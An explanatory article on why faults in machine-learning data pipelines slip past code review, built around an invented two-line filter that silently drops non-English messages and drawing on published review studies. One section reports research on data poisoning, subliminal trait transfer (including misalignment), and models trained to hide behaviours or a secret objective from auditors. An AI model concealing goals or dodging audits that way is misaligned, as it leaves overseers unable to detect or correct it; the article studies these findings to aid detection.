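# Code review of machine-learning data pipelines: why small changes go unnoticed and which checks find them

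## What is a training-data pipeline, and what does the reviewer of a change see?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. A language model learns from documents, conversations and worked tasks, while a program that sorts customer complaints learns from old complaints that clerks have already categorised. Most of this material isn't usable as it arrives, so a chain of programs fetches it, removes the junk, converts the rest to one format, attaches the right answers and stores the result. This chain is called a data pipeline, and each item that passes through it (a web page, a message, a question with its answer) is called a record.

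*On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) describes a pipeline as a series of separate components. Each takes a defined input and returns a defined output, which becomes the input of the next. An engineer can therefore rewrite one component without changing the others. But if an early component drops a record, the later components don't receive it, and nothing in their input shows that it is missing.

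In companies, most of this runs unattended. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers and found that data preparation ran on a schedule, often with model retraining as a task in the same chain. Retraining intervals ranged from an hour to a few months. Before a new model reached more users, engineers reviewed its scores. A change to pipeline code can therefore end up in a working model without anyone opening a data file.

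### From raw material to training set

The first step is to collect text. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which presents a small Hindi language model, starts from published datasets and adds pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A blocklist removes unwanted sites, and a tool then extracts the text from each remaining page. Extraction affects what a model can learn. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), open-source extraction tools often corrupt or drop mathematics and program code, so Beam's developers used their own parser.

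Where real examples are scarce, developers have a model write them, which is called synthetic generation. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes such a pipeline for the languages of India. For twelve well-resourced languages, one model translates the source documents, assesses the translations and rewrites those that fail. For eight others, a different model translates, the acceptance threshold varies by language, and failed translations are not rewritten. Santali and Manipuri have their own pipelines. A special-case branch is a condition in code that treats some records differently from the rest, by skipping, relabelling or repairing them. The special-case branches in this project are deliberate and documented.

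Filtering removes what the developers do not want. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual steps:

- removing near-duplicates
- discarding text to which a reference model assigns a very low probability
- checking format by rule
- keeping only records that score well with a judge, which is itself a model

Many of these steps compare a score with a threshold, and wanted material can fall on the wrong side. Beam's developers found that a common set of web filters, at its usual thresholds, removed a substantial amount of high-quality technical text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a Dutch dataset, notes that a Dutch-language filter might score dialects as less Dutch and so drop them more readily than standard Dutch. The dataset's team ranked a sample of its data by score and read examples close to the cut-off before setting the thresholds. The Hindi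 project ran a fast, broad language detector before a more precise one to avoid discarding scarce Hindi text too early.

These filters all ran as designed, but their mistakes fell, or risked falling, mostly on one slice of the data. A slice is a subset that shares some property, such as all records in one language.

Transformation puts the remaining records into a common form. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention converting data formats and bringing numbers onto one scale; the Indian project also rewrites text in Latin letters. Finally, the pipeline splits the records into a training set for teaching the model, a validation set for comparing settings, and a test set for the final measurement. This method assumes that all three sets represent the real problem. If the same faulty pipeline produces all three, they share its faults, which is one reason tests may not reveal them.

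### Labelling code

A label is the answer, score or reward attached to a record. People supply many labels, but the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues complained that this was expensive and that labellers disagreed with one another. Programs produce other labels. Labelling code is the code that determines which label a record receives, and it includes automated graders and test suites.

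Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. Graders written as code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Graders that use a language model handle open-ended answers better, but their results vary between runs and need calibrating against human judgement. For programming tasks, the grader is typically a test suite, which runs the submitted code and checks the results.

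Labelling code can be very short. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service that the company is retiring, describes a string check with several settings. Under `eq`, an answer earns 1 only if it matches the reference exactly, while under `ilike` it earns 1 if it contains the reference anywhere, regardless of case. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital is Paris", changing `eq` to `ilike` raises the grade from 0 to 1. A model-run grader in the same service consists largely of an English instruction (give 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a similar meaning, otherwise 0), so rewording it can change the labels.

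The service also gives a grade of 0 when a Python grader crashes or returns an invalid value, or when a model-run grader returns something other than a number. This is a fallback, a value or procedure that code uses instead of stopping when the normal step fails. It keeps a long training run going, but a wrong answer also gets 0. Although OpenAI marks the failed Python result as invalid, the grade alone does not show whether the answer was wrong or the grader broke. When a fault produces wrong output without an error, crash or failed test, engineers call it a silent failure.

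### How a change gets approved

Teams that maintain pipelines mostly use the same review procedure as other programmers. In the procedure Google has published, an engineer edits the code and uploads the edit with a short description. The review tool displays the diff, which is the lines the change would add and remove. One or more colleagues read the diff and attach comments to particular lines. The engineer revises and uploads again, perhaps several times, until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", or LGTM. The engineer may then commit it to the shared code.

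At Google, an LGTM means that the code does what its author says it does and that another engineer can understand it. Two other approvals confirm that the change belongs in that part of the codebase and that it follows the conventions of the programming language. One person can often give all three, but none of them covers the data that the code will produce.

GitHub, a widely used code-hosting service, calls a proposed change a pull request. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* recommends reviewing the changed files one at a time and marking each as viewed, which updates a progress bar. The reviewer then comments, approves or requests changes. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests.

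All of this directs attention to lines of code. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* asks reviewers to read every changed line, but says that if there is a stakeholder review, they need not run the change unless doing so helps them understand it. Google's guide for reviewers also tells them to look at every line of code, but sometimes lets them scan over data files. This seems sensible for most software. For example, an experienced programmer who reads a changed tax formula can work out what it will do to an invoice.

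A pipeline change is harder to judge this way, because its effect depends on how many records meet a condition, and which ones. The review tool shows the reviewer the code but not those records.

A diff could hardly display all the training data. According to *Repository limits*, GitHub caps a pull request's diff at 20,000 lines or 1 MB and automatically loads only the first 400 lines of any single file. Teams can also keep large files in a separate store, and GitHub's *About Git Large File Storage* explains that the repository then holds only a pointer to each file. The author may well have run the new code on a sample and studied the result, but the reviewer won't see that work unless the author describes it. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of review by AI agents, makes the general point that a final diff reveals little about how the code came about.

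A reviewer also can't judge a change's effect from the size of its diff. Several engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues kept their changes as small as possible, partly to get faster reviews, and in large organisations they mostly edited configuration files, where a change may be a single number. The paper also cites a principle from earlier work at Google, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", with the example of a default value that changes from 0 to -1 and drastically alters a system's behaviour.

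### A two-line change

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A company trains a model on 1,000,000 customer-support messages, of which 60,000 are not in English. One step of the pipeline runs a language detector on each message and stores the result. When the detector cannot settle on a language it returns an error value, which the pipeline has so far stored like any other result, keeping the message. An engineer finds these values a nuisance in a later step and proposes a change with the description "Skip messages when language detection fails". The diff, in simplified code, looks like this:

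```
  for message in messages:
      language = detect_language(message.text)
+     if language == ERROR:
+         continue
      message.language = language
      output.append(message)
```

The plus signs mark the added lines. The `continue` statement skips to the next message, so a message with a detection error never reaches the last line, which would add it to the output.

A reviewer would probably like this change because it is short, matches its description, and handles an error that the old code passed along. A message whose language a detector cannot determine also sounds like junk, such as a row of symbols or an empty form. A careful reviewer might ask for a test. The author would write one that feeds in such a message and confirms that the code drops it, and the test would pass. Approval would be correct by Google's criteria for an LGTM, since the code does what its description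 says and anyone can understand it.

The diff does not show the following counts.

| | Before the change | Skipped | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English messages | 940,000 | 3,000 | 937,000 |
| Non-English messages | 60,000 | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| All messages | 1,000,000 | 18,000 | 982,000 |
| Non-English share | 6.0% | 83.3% | 4.6% |

The pipeline loses 1.8% of its records, which many teams might accept without investigating. But the detector fails on a quarter of the non-English messages and only about one in three hundred English ones. If it had failed equally often on both, about 1,080 of the 18,000 skipped messages would have been non-English, and the non-English share of the data would have stayed at 6.0%. The two added lines would be the same either way. The loss may not matter to a company that answers only English speakers, but a company that wants its model to serve everybody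 has lost 15,000 of the examples it had fewest of.

A count by language might not expose the loss. If the team counts with the same detector, it finds 937,000 English and 45,000 non-English messages both before and after the change, and the only difference is that the row for detector errors disappears. To see that the number of non-English messages fell from 60,000 to 45,000, the team has to count by a property that does not come from the detector, such as the language setting in each customer's account.

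Keeping the messages in the repository, one per line, would not help much either. Deleting 18,000 lines stays within GitHub's limit of 20,000, but the 500 KB limit for a single file allows fewer than thirty bytes per message, and most complaints are longer than that.

Some pipelines record what they reject. The Indian project records provenance (which source data, code version and settings produced a dataset), at least for sources and quality decisions, so its developers can trace a translation back to the original document. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that attaches a reason to every rejected sample, and criticizes the separate tools in common use for making it difficult to find out why a sample is missing. The two lines in the example keep no list of what they skip, so the only trace after the run is that the output has 18,000 fewer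 messages than the input.

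## Why can a model trained on wrong data still pass its tests?

Suppose the company in the invented example approves its two-line change. That night the pipeline skips 18,000 messages, 15,000 of them non-English, and by morning the company has a new model. The team will probably investigate only if a program stops, a test fails or a score drops noticeably, and quite possibly none of these will happen.

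### Faults that raise no error

Much ordinary software catches some bad input. A payroll program, for example, will usually stop if it receives a name where it expects a salary. Training code catches less of it, because a wrong label has the same format as a right one and the training procedure fits the model to either. Faults in the data therefore tend not to produce an error.

Some of the best evidence on such faults comes from 45- to 75-minute interviews that Shankar and colleagues conducted in the 2021–22 academic year. Every participant had been responsible for a model in live use, at companies with fewer than 100 to more than 1,000 employees. The researchers recruited in rounds, each time looking for kinds of company they had missed, and stopped when new interviews produced no new themes.

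Four of the 18 engineers mentioned flipped labels, where the code swaps yes and no. Four mentioned data leakage, in which a model trains on information that it won't have in use. Leakage can raise the test score, and teams typically found it only after the model had gone live and made several wrong predictions. Most of the other bugs came up only once. An engineer in cloud computing found that the pipeline's fill-in value for missing data had become corrupted. Someone at a small language-technology company had forgotten to strip apostrophes and other special characters. At a company that makes recommender systems, half the fields in one structured input had been empty for a "long time".

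A manager at a large autonomous-vehicle company described a code change that added data augmentation (training on altered copies of existing examples) but had two variables swapped. Training accuracy was high, so it did not reveal the bug. A code reviewer noticed the swap, and the manager could think of no way to have found it "besides someone just curiously reading the code".

This case supports ordinary code review, but a reader who knew what the two variables meant could see in the code that they were in the wrong places. The two lines that skip messages contain no such mistake. Somebody also caught this bug, and nobody can report the bugs that remain undetected. The interviews show that these faults occur in working systems, but not how often.

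Faulty data can cause detectable problems in a model even when no program crashes. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024) trained neural networks on both flawed and cleaned data for tasks such as finding vulnerable code. They logged the networks' weights and gradients (the quantities that determine how training adjusts each weight). Flawed code data made the gradients unstable, while flawed text data led to overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its examples and does badly on new ones. Similar symptoms appeared in six further datasets, and the models trained on clean data showed none of them.

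This suggests that teams could learn something by monitoring the training run. However, the comparison required a clean dataset, which a team with an undetected fault does not have. For processing steps, Shah and colleagues also tested only missing ones. They left out steps that run but do the wrong thing, such as a rule that skips the wrong messages, because they knew of no systematic way to simulate them.

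### No exact answer to test against

An ordinary software test compares a program's output with the output the programmer expects. Testers call the source of that expected output an oracle. *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?* (Leotta, Olianas and colleagues, 2019) explains why machine learning often lacks one. Nobody knows in advance what a trained model should output for new cases, or what accuracy a correct program would reach on a given dataset. Disappointing accuracy may be due to a bug, but it may also be due to noisy labels, a training set that represents the problem badly, or an unsuitable algorithm.

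Some questions about a pipeline have exact answers, such as whether the two added lines drop a message when the detector fails. But there is no exact answer to whether the remaining 982,000 messages are the right ones to train on.

Metamorphic testing is a partial remedy. It checks how two outputs relate when nobody knows what either should be. Leotta and colleagues give the example of a search engine. A tester can't say how many results "machine learning" should return, but the narrower query "machine learning algorithms" should not return more. For the customer messages, a tester could require that translating a message into another language never changes whether the pipeline keeps it. That test would probably have exposed the two-line change. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and writing a complete set of such rules is almost impossible.

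The same paper reports an experiment on how often a bug shows up in the results. The researchers took two standard learning algorithms, a small neural network and logistic regression, from a widely used Python library. They used a tool to make 1,308 altered copies, each with one plausible programming mistake, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and ran every copy on nine small datasets.

| Outcome, as a share of runs | Neural network | Logistic regression |
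|---|---|---|
| The altered line never ran | 39% | 51% |
| The line ran, but accuracy did not change | 25% | 25% |
| Crash or other error | 27% | 18% |
| No error, but different accuracy | 9% | 5% |

So in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the runs, the bug made no difference to the score, often because the altered line dealt with a situation that never arose in that dataset. Among the runs where accuracy changed without an error, about one in seven scored better than the original. About 1% of the bugs were what the researchers called dangerous, meaning that the program ran normally on most datasets but gave drastically worse results in rare cases. The damage could also vary widely between datasets, as when one altered line in the logistic regression lowered accuracy by 85 points on one dataset and by less than 4 on another.

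This result is old and covers small, classical algorithms. The mistakes were also in the learning code rather than the code that prepares data, so we can infer little about a modern pipeline from the percentages. The experiment compared only overall accuracy, so a bug that changed which predictions were wrong, but not how many, would have counted as having no effect.

### What the overall score leaves out

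That limitation matters a good deal for the customer messages, 6% of which are not in English. For example, if the old model handles 90% of English messages and 80% of the others correctly, its overall accuracy is 0.94 × 90 + 0.06 × 80 = 89.4%. If the change then lowers accuracy on non-English messages by 8 points, to 72%, overall accuracy falls by 0.06 × 8 = 0.48 points, to 88.9%.

A team could easily attribute a half-point difference to chance. If it draws a fresh test set of 10,000 messages for each model, sampling alone can move the difference between two overall scores by almost 0.9 points in either direction (at the 95% level). A separate score for the 600 or so non-English messages would have a wider margin, about 5 points, but a fall of 8 points would still exceed it.

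All this assumes that the test set still has its non-English messages. If the same pipeline produces the test set, the new rule skips a quarter of them there too, and the score falls only if the model got worse on the messages that remain. Training lost the messages that the language detector could not handle, perhaps very short ones or ones that mix two languages, and the model may have got worse only on messages like these. An average fall of 8 points across the non-English messages could be a fall of 32 points on that quarter and no fall on the rest. The test would then show no fall, because that quarter is no longer in the test set.

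| | Old model, original test set | New model, original test set | New model, filtered test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on English messages | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on non-English messages | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| Non-English share of test set | 6.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.4% | 88.9% | 89.5% |

On the filtered test set, the new model scores slightly higher than the old one did, because the test now contains fewer of the messages on which both models do worse. If the damage were spread evenly over all non-English messages, the overall score on the filtered test set would fall, but only by about 0.2 points.

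Flipped labels can go unnoticed in the same way. If a spam filter's labelling code reverses every label in both the training set and the test set, a model that scores 95% on the test is right about 5% of the time in use. If the code had reversed only the training labels, the test score would have been about 5% and the team would have noticed immediately.

Reporting scores by slice helps with the first of these problems, the small slice lost in a large average. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper from Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues suggested that slice-by-slice metrics could be extremely useful for detecting changes in a model's predictions. Some of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed worked this way. A manager in banking grouped records by the model's errors and made a separate validation set for each group on which the model did badly.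 At the language-technology company, three people met weekly to review failed live predictions, and analysts then collected more data like them.

Cases collected from live use also help because they can reach the test set without passing through the faulty filter. Choosing the slices is difficult. Teams often overlook a group of users until after release, and an engineering manager in advertising said that even very experienced colleagues questioned the process because there were so many metrics to look at. In the example, if there were no automated test of the data's distribution, someone would have to suspect a language problem and then define the slices without using the failing detector.

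### Late outcomes and entangled inputs

Errors that the test set missed may eventually show up in real use. Many of the companies in the interviews release a new model in stages, to a growing share of users, and a large gap between test accuracy and live accuracy right after release was a common symptom of a bug. But a team can't measure live accuracy until it knows the true outcomes, which often arrive late. An engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues that feedback took at least two weeks and sometimes never came. In two weeks, a company that retrains its model daily could train fourteen models on faulty data.

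Teams can pay people to label live data sooner, but they may get few labels. One marketing company hired freelancers to label about 20 items a day. If the customer-support company did the same with randomly chosen messages, it would label just over one non-English message a day and need about 500 days to collect 600.

Even with prompt feedback, the damage from a change can appear elsewhere in the model because of what Sculley and colleagues at Google call entanglement. A model combines many inputs, and training sets the weight of each based on all the others. When the distribution of one input changes, or an input is added or removed, the weights of the others may change too. The researchers summarize this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and also apply it to sampling methods, thresholds and data selection, which pipeline changes typically alter.

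A correct repair can therefore do harm. In one of their examples, an input is badly calibrated for a while, and a model learns to compensate for it. When the input's owners correct it without announcing the change, the compensation makes the model's output wrong. In another, a company changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new ones in the data. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers because it looks obsolete, but the model still relies on them for some products. In either case, the changed component could pass all its own tests.

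Knowing which models depend on a given piece of data would help, but data dependencies are harder to trace than code dependencies. Compilers can trace which programs use a function, but in 2015 Sculley and colleagues found that similar tools for data were far less common. They also warned that the people who maintain a system may not know about some users of its output.

### How little data matters, and whether reading it is enough

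The two-line change removes 1.8% of the records, but a low percentage is not enough reason to dismiss a data fault. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that a small, roughly constant number of documents can alter the behaviour of models of very different sizes.

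A careful reviewer might read a sample of the records instead. For many faults this is a good idea, since a reader can spot a garbled text or a plainly wrong label. But experiments on what researchers call subliminal learning suggest that data can change a model in ways that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. In the version by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the experiment goes like this:

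1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 answers.
3. They train a student, which starts as the same model without the instruction, on those numbers.
4. They put 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" to the student, 100 times each, and count how often it mentions cats.

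After training, the student sometimes mentions cats much more often than before, although cats appear nowhere in the data. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that the original study trained a second student on sequences from a model without the preference, to rule out an effect of the numbers themselves. The traits in the original study also included misalignment, a tendency toward behaviour that developers don't want.

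Later work has found the same thing in data closer to what pipelines handle. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight of its new training tasks, even after rule-based matching and a language model had screened the data for references to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The meaning of the text seems to have made little difference, since a preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

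Researchers are still working out the mechanism. One hypothesis, summarized by Nief and colleagues, is that some tokens (the word fragments and digits a model produces) are linked inside the model, so making one more likely also makes an unrelated one more likely. Another group traced the transfer to the places in the data where the teacher and the student would predict different tokens. When the group excluded those tokens from training, the effect disappeared.

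It is easy to imagine an accident along these lines. An engineer adds one sentence to the instructions of a model that writes synthetic customer messages, the messages look normal and pass every filter, and the new model picks up a habit that nobody asked for. How likely this is in practice is much less clear, because the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues observed it only with LoRA, a common and cheap training method that leaves a model's original weights W₀ fixed and learns a correction to them:

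W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are two narrow matrices, the rank r is the dimension they share, and α sets the strength of the correction. A low rank allows only simple corrections. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, varied by animal, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It did not appear in Llama 3.1. Most of the evidence also comes from a teacher and student that start as the same model, and *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* describes the results across different models as mixed.

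Still, the effect may be more than an artifact. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) agree that it is typically absent when all the weights are free to change. But they found that explicit penalties on how far training can move a model can induce strong transfer, and that adding more data strengthens it. So the same records might transmit a trait in one training run and not in another, depending on settings outside the pipeline's code.

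Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one experiment, they trained a model called Qwen on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, using a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. The baseline rate of answers mentioning wolves was 8.9%. After training at rank 8, the rate was 97.9% with the same system prompt, 13.0% with none and 0.9% with Qwen's own default prompt. A team that tested only with the default prompt would have concluded that training had not made the model more likely to mention wolves.

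Data attribution, which estimates how much each training record contributed to a behaviour, might reveal a problem that reading the records does not, but the full title of *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) gives the answer "Not Reliably". *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports better results for its own method, which identified and prevented the transfer without harming performance on the task. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests the simpler approach of tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. This would give a reviewer reason to question a change of generating model, or of its instructions, even when the output looks the same.

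### Auditing the finished model

Teams can also look for unwanted behaviour in the finished model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works when the auditor has no access to the training data. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each model not to admit its behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best additional tool, which had a second model write varied passages for the audited model to continue.

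The agent's success depended heavily on the behaviour. Using ordinary chat, it identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. An accidental data fault should be easier to find in one respect, since nobody has trained the model to hide it. But a team that has just retrained its model on schedule doesn't know there is something to find, as the agent did with each model.

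VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of researchers to work out what the objective was. The three teams that received the model's weights and a sample of its training data succeeded. The fourth could only send queries to the model, and it failed despite extensive efforts. This is encouraging, but there were only four teams, and the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, because the successful teams had both.

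Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that audits of the finished model mostly missed a hidden loyalty, while a check of the training data picked out the bad examples.

Access to the training data therefore probably helps auditors if they can recognize the bad records when they read them. They would see nothing wrong with a list of numbers from a teacher model that favors cats. An auditor at the customer-support company would also find nothing wrong with the 45,000 non-English messages in its training set, because the fault is that another 15,000 are missing.

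## What do human reviewers notice, and what do they miss?

A faulty change is easiest to stop before it is merged into the shared code, when a colleague reads the diff. Reviewers sometimes catch data faults at this stage, as they did with the two swapped variables at the autonomous-vehicle company. Four studies of ordinary software, published in 2021 and 2022, help explain why a reviewer might catch that fault and still approve the two lines that skip customer messages.

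### Faults that show in the code and faults that don't

One way to find what reviewers miss is to look for bugs reported after approval. Khoshnoud, Rezaei Nasab and colleagues did this for 77 open-source Apache projects in *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022). Of 16,779 merged pull requests (proposed changes that had been added to the shared code), 3,261 had reviews or comments dated after the merge. Three analysts divided these up and found 224 in which someone reported a bug. They then classified the bugs and excluded 51 pull requests that gave too little information, which left 187 missed bugs in 173 pull requests.

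| Category | What it covers | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Code that departs from the requirements or the programmer's intention | 96 | 51.3% |
| Build | Failure to compile, link or finish building | 29 | 15.5% |
| Analysis checks | Failed automatic checks, such as a missing licence notice | 17 | 9.1% |
| Compatibility | Failure on some systems or with a new library version | 14 | 7.5% |
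| Concurrency | Parallel operations that interfere with one another | 8 | 4.3% |
| Configuration | Wrong settings, such as time limits, and errors in underlying software | 8 | 4.3% |
| User interface | Wrong images, links or page structure | 4 | 2.1% |
| API | Wrong use of another component's functions | 4 | 2.1% |
| Security | Weaknesses that an attacker could use | 4 | 2.1% |
| Memory | Memory that a program fails to manage properly | 3 | 1.6% |

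More than a third of the semantic bugs (35 of 96) were in exception handling, the code that decides what happens when a step fails. The rule that skips customer messages is an example of such code.

We can't calculate reviewers' recall, the share of all real faults they find, from this study because it did not count the bugs they caught. Half of the missed bugs also came from a single project, Kafka. A more important limitation for data code is that the study listed a bug only if somebody later mentioned it on the same pull request. People notice a broken build quickly but may never comment on a silent failure, so the table probably underrepresents silent failures. Even an analyst who saw the two-line change might not have called it a bug, because it does what its author intended and the company had no written requirement about non-English messages.

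In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared security defects that reviewers caught with ones they missed in Chromium OS, the open-source project on which Google's laptop operating system is based. They searched the comments in 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for 105 security-related words, read the matches, and confirmed 516 reviews in which a reviewer had caught a real defect. From the project's bug tracker, they took 239 security defects that had escaped review. They traced these through the code's history to the 374 changes that had introduced them, which gave them 374 reviews that had missed a defect.

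The researchers assembled the two groups separately, so comparing 516 with 374 doesn't measure recall. The differences between the fifteen types of defect are more informative.

| Type of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty coordination of parallel operations | 109 | 13 |
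| Mishandled exceptional conditions | 58 | 22 |
| Missing or wrong checks on input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Data processing errors | 0 | 10 |

Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognize from a few lines and to miss those that require running the code or understanding a larger part of it. For example, a reviewer can spot a dangerous function by its name, but has to think of every input a program might receive to judge whether it checks its input properly.

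The search words may explain part of this contrast. They include "race", "deadlock" and the names of several dangerous functions, but not "validate" or "sanitize", so the search would have missed a comment that said only "please validate this". I doubt this explains a difference as large as 53 to 0 against 9 to 72, but the exact proportions deserve little weight.

By this account, the two-line change is more like a missing input check than like the swapped variables, because the harm it does depends on which messages reach it.

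### Where reviewers' attention goes

The Chromium OS study also tested which of 18 features of the reviews and the code distinguished the reviews that caught the defect. After the researchers removed features that largely duplicated others, nine made a statistically significant difference. In the table below, an odds ratio above 1 means the odds of catching the defect rose with the feature, and a ratio below 1 means they fell.

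| Feature | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| The change was a bug fix | 4.55 |
| Reviewer's share of all earlier reviews of the file | 1.83 |
| Complexity of the file | 1.12 |
| Duration of the review | 1.01 |
| Number of reviews between this author and this reviewer | 1.01 |
| Reviewer's total number of earlier reviews | 0.99 |
| Number of review comments on the file | 0.98 |
| Number of earlier changes to the file | 0.97 |
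| Number of directories that the change touched | 0.76 |

Each ratio applies to one unit of its feature, so the sizes of the ratios are not comparable. A ratio of 0.99 for each earlier review can add up to a large effect for someone who has done hundreds. The number of directories had the most predictive power. It is also a proxy for the size of the change, because the researchers dropped the number of changed lines from the model for being too closely correlated with the number of directories.

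Reviewers who had often reviewed the same file were better at finding security defects, but those who had done many reviews overall were worse. Paul and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers may get tired or hurry, or that finding security defects takes a skill that other reviewing doesn't teach, but their data don't show which explanation is right. The number of reviewers on a change made no measurable difference.

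Reviewers do not pay equal attention to every part of a change. GitHub and similar tools list the changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of changed lines and several other differences.

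Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed bugs, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files, without telling them that it contained two planted bugs. One bug left level 2 customers out of a 10% discount that, according to the documentation beside the code, applied to levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing `break` statement, which doubled the shipping cost to the United Kingdom. For some participants, the discount bug was in the first file and the shipping bug in the last, and for the rest the positions were swapped.

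| Planted bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount-rule bug were 64% lower when it was in the last file, a statistically significant difference. For the missing `break`, the difference could easily be due to chance. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them believed that the position of the bugs had not affected their result.

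I was most struck by the low overall recall in this experiment. The five files had 44 to 63 lines each, and 30 of the 106 participants found neither bug.

A reviewer of the two-line change would have had none of these difficulties, because the diff is in one file and there is nothing else in it to distract them. Splitting up large changes and putting the risky files first are probably good habits, but they wouldn't have helped here.

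### Telling reviewers what to look for

If reviewers miss a fault because they are thinking about something else, telling them what to look for should help. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 150 participants and a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. The change had two security flaws. It wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm with well-known weaknesses.

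The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One received no special instructions, and another was told that the researchers were interested in security problems. The other two were told the same and also given a checklist. One of them got a 22-item list based on a widely used industry guide, and the other got a 7-item list with only the questions relevant to this change.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
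|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Of the 117 participants who had the instruction, 84 (72%) found at least one flaw, three times the share among those without it (8 of 33, or 24%). Braz and colleagues describe this as an eightfold increase, which is true of the odds.

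The researchers detected no added benefit from the checklists. This is more surprising for the short list, since every item on it applied to the code. But each group had only 41 people, so the difference between 61% and 68% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, and the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit. It also didn't test a checklist without the instruction, though a team might well use one that way.

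Participants' explanations suggest why the checklists helped so little. Most of those who had a checklist and still missed the weak algorithm said they lacked the knowledge to spot it. Asking whether the algorithm is secure doesn't help someone who believes MD5 is secure. Others had found the flaw before they reached the checklist item about it. Still, 32 of the 76 people with a checklist thought it had helped, and some said it had prompted them to recheck code they had passed over.

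For data code, this suggests that a team should tell reviewers which faults it is worried about, for example by asking them to look for records that a change drops or relabels. I expect this to help, though the experiment tested only security. The effect might well be smaller for data code, because both security flaws were visible in the 160 lines. A reviewer looking for lost records will see that the two-line change drops messages, as its description says, but won't see that most of those messages are not in English. The instruction would be most useful if it led the reviewer to ask the author for a count by language.

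### What reviewers of data code lack

None of the four studies was designed to examine code that prepares training data, so their percentages don't apply to it. The pattern in the Chromium OS study probably does, because reviewers of data code have even less of the context they need.

Reviewers of data pipelines don't have the data that the code will process. A security reviewer can imagine a hostile input, such as a name that contains a database command, but it is much harder to imagine how often a language detector fails on real customer messages, and in which languages.

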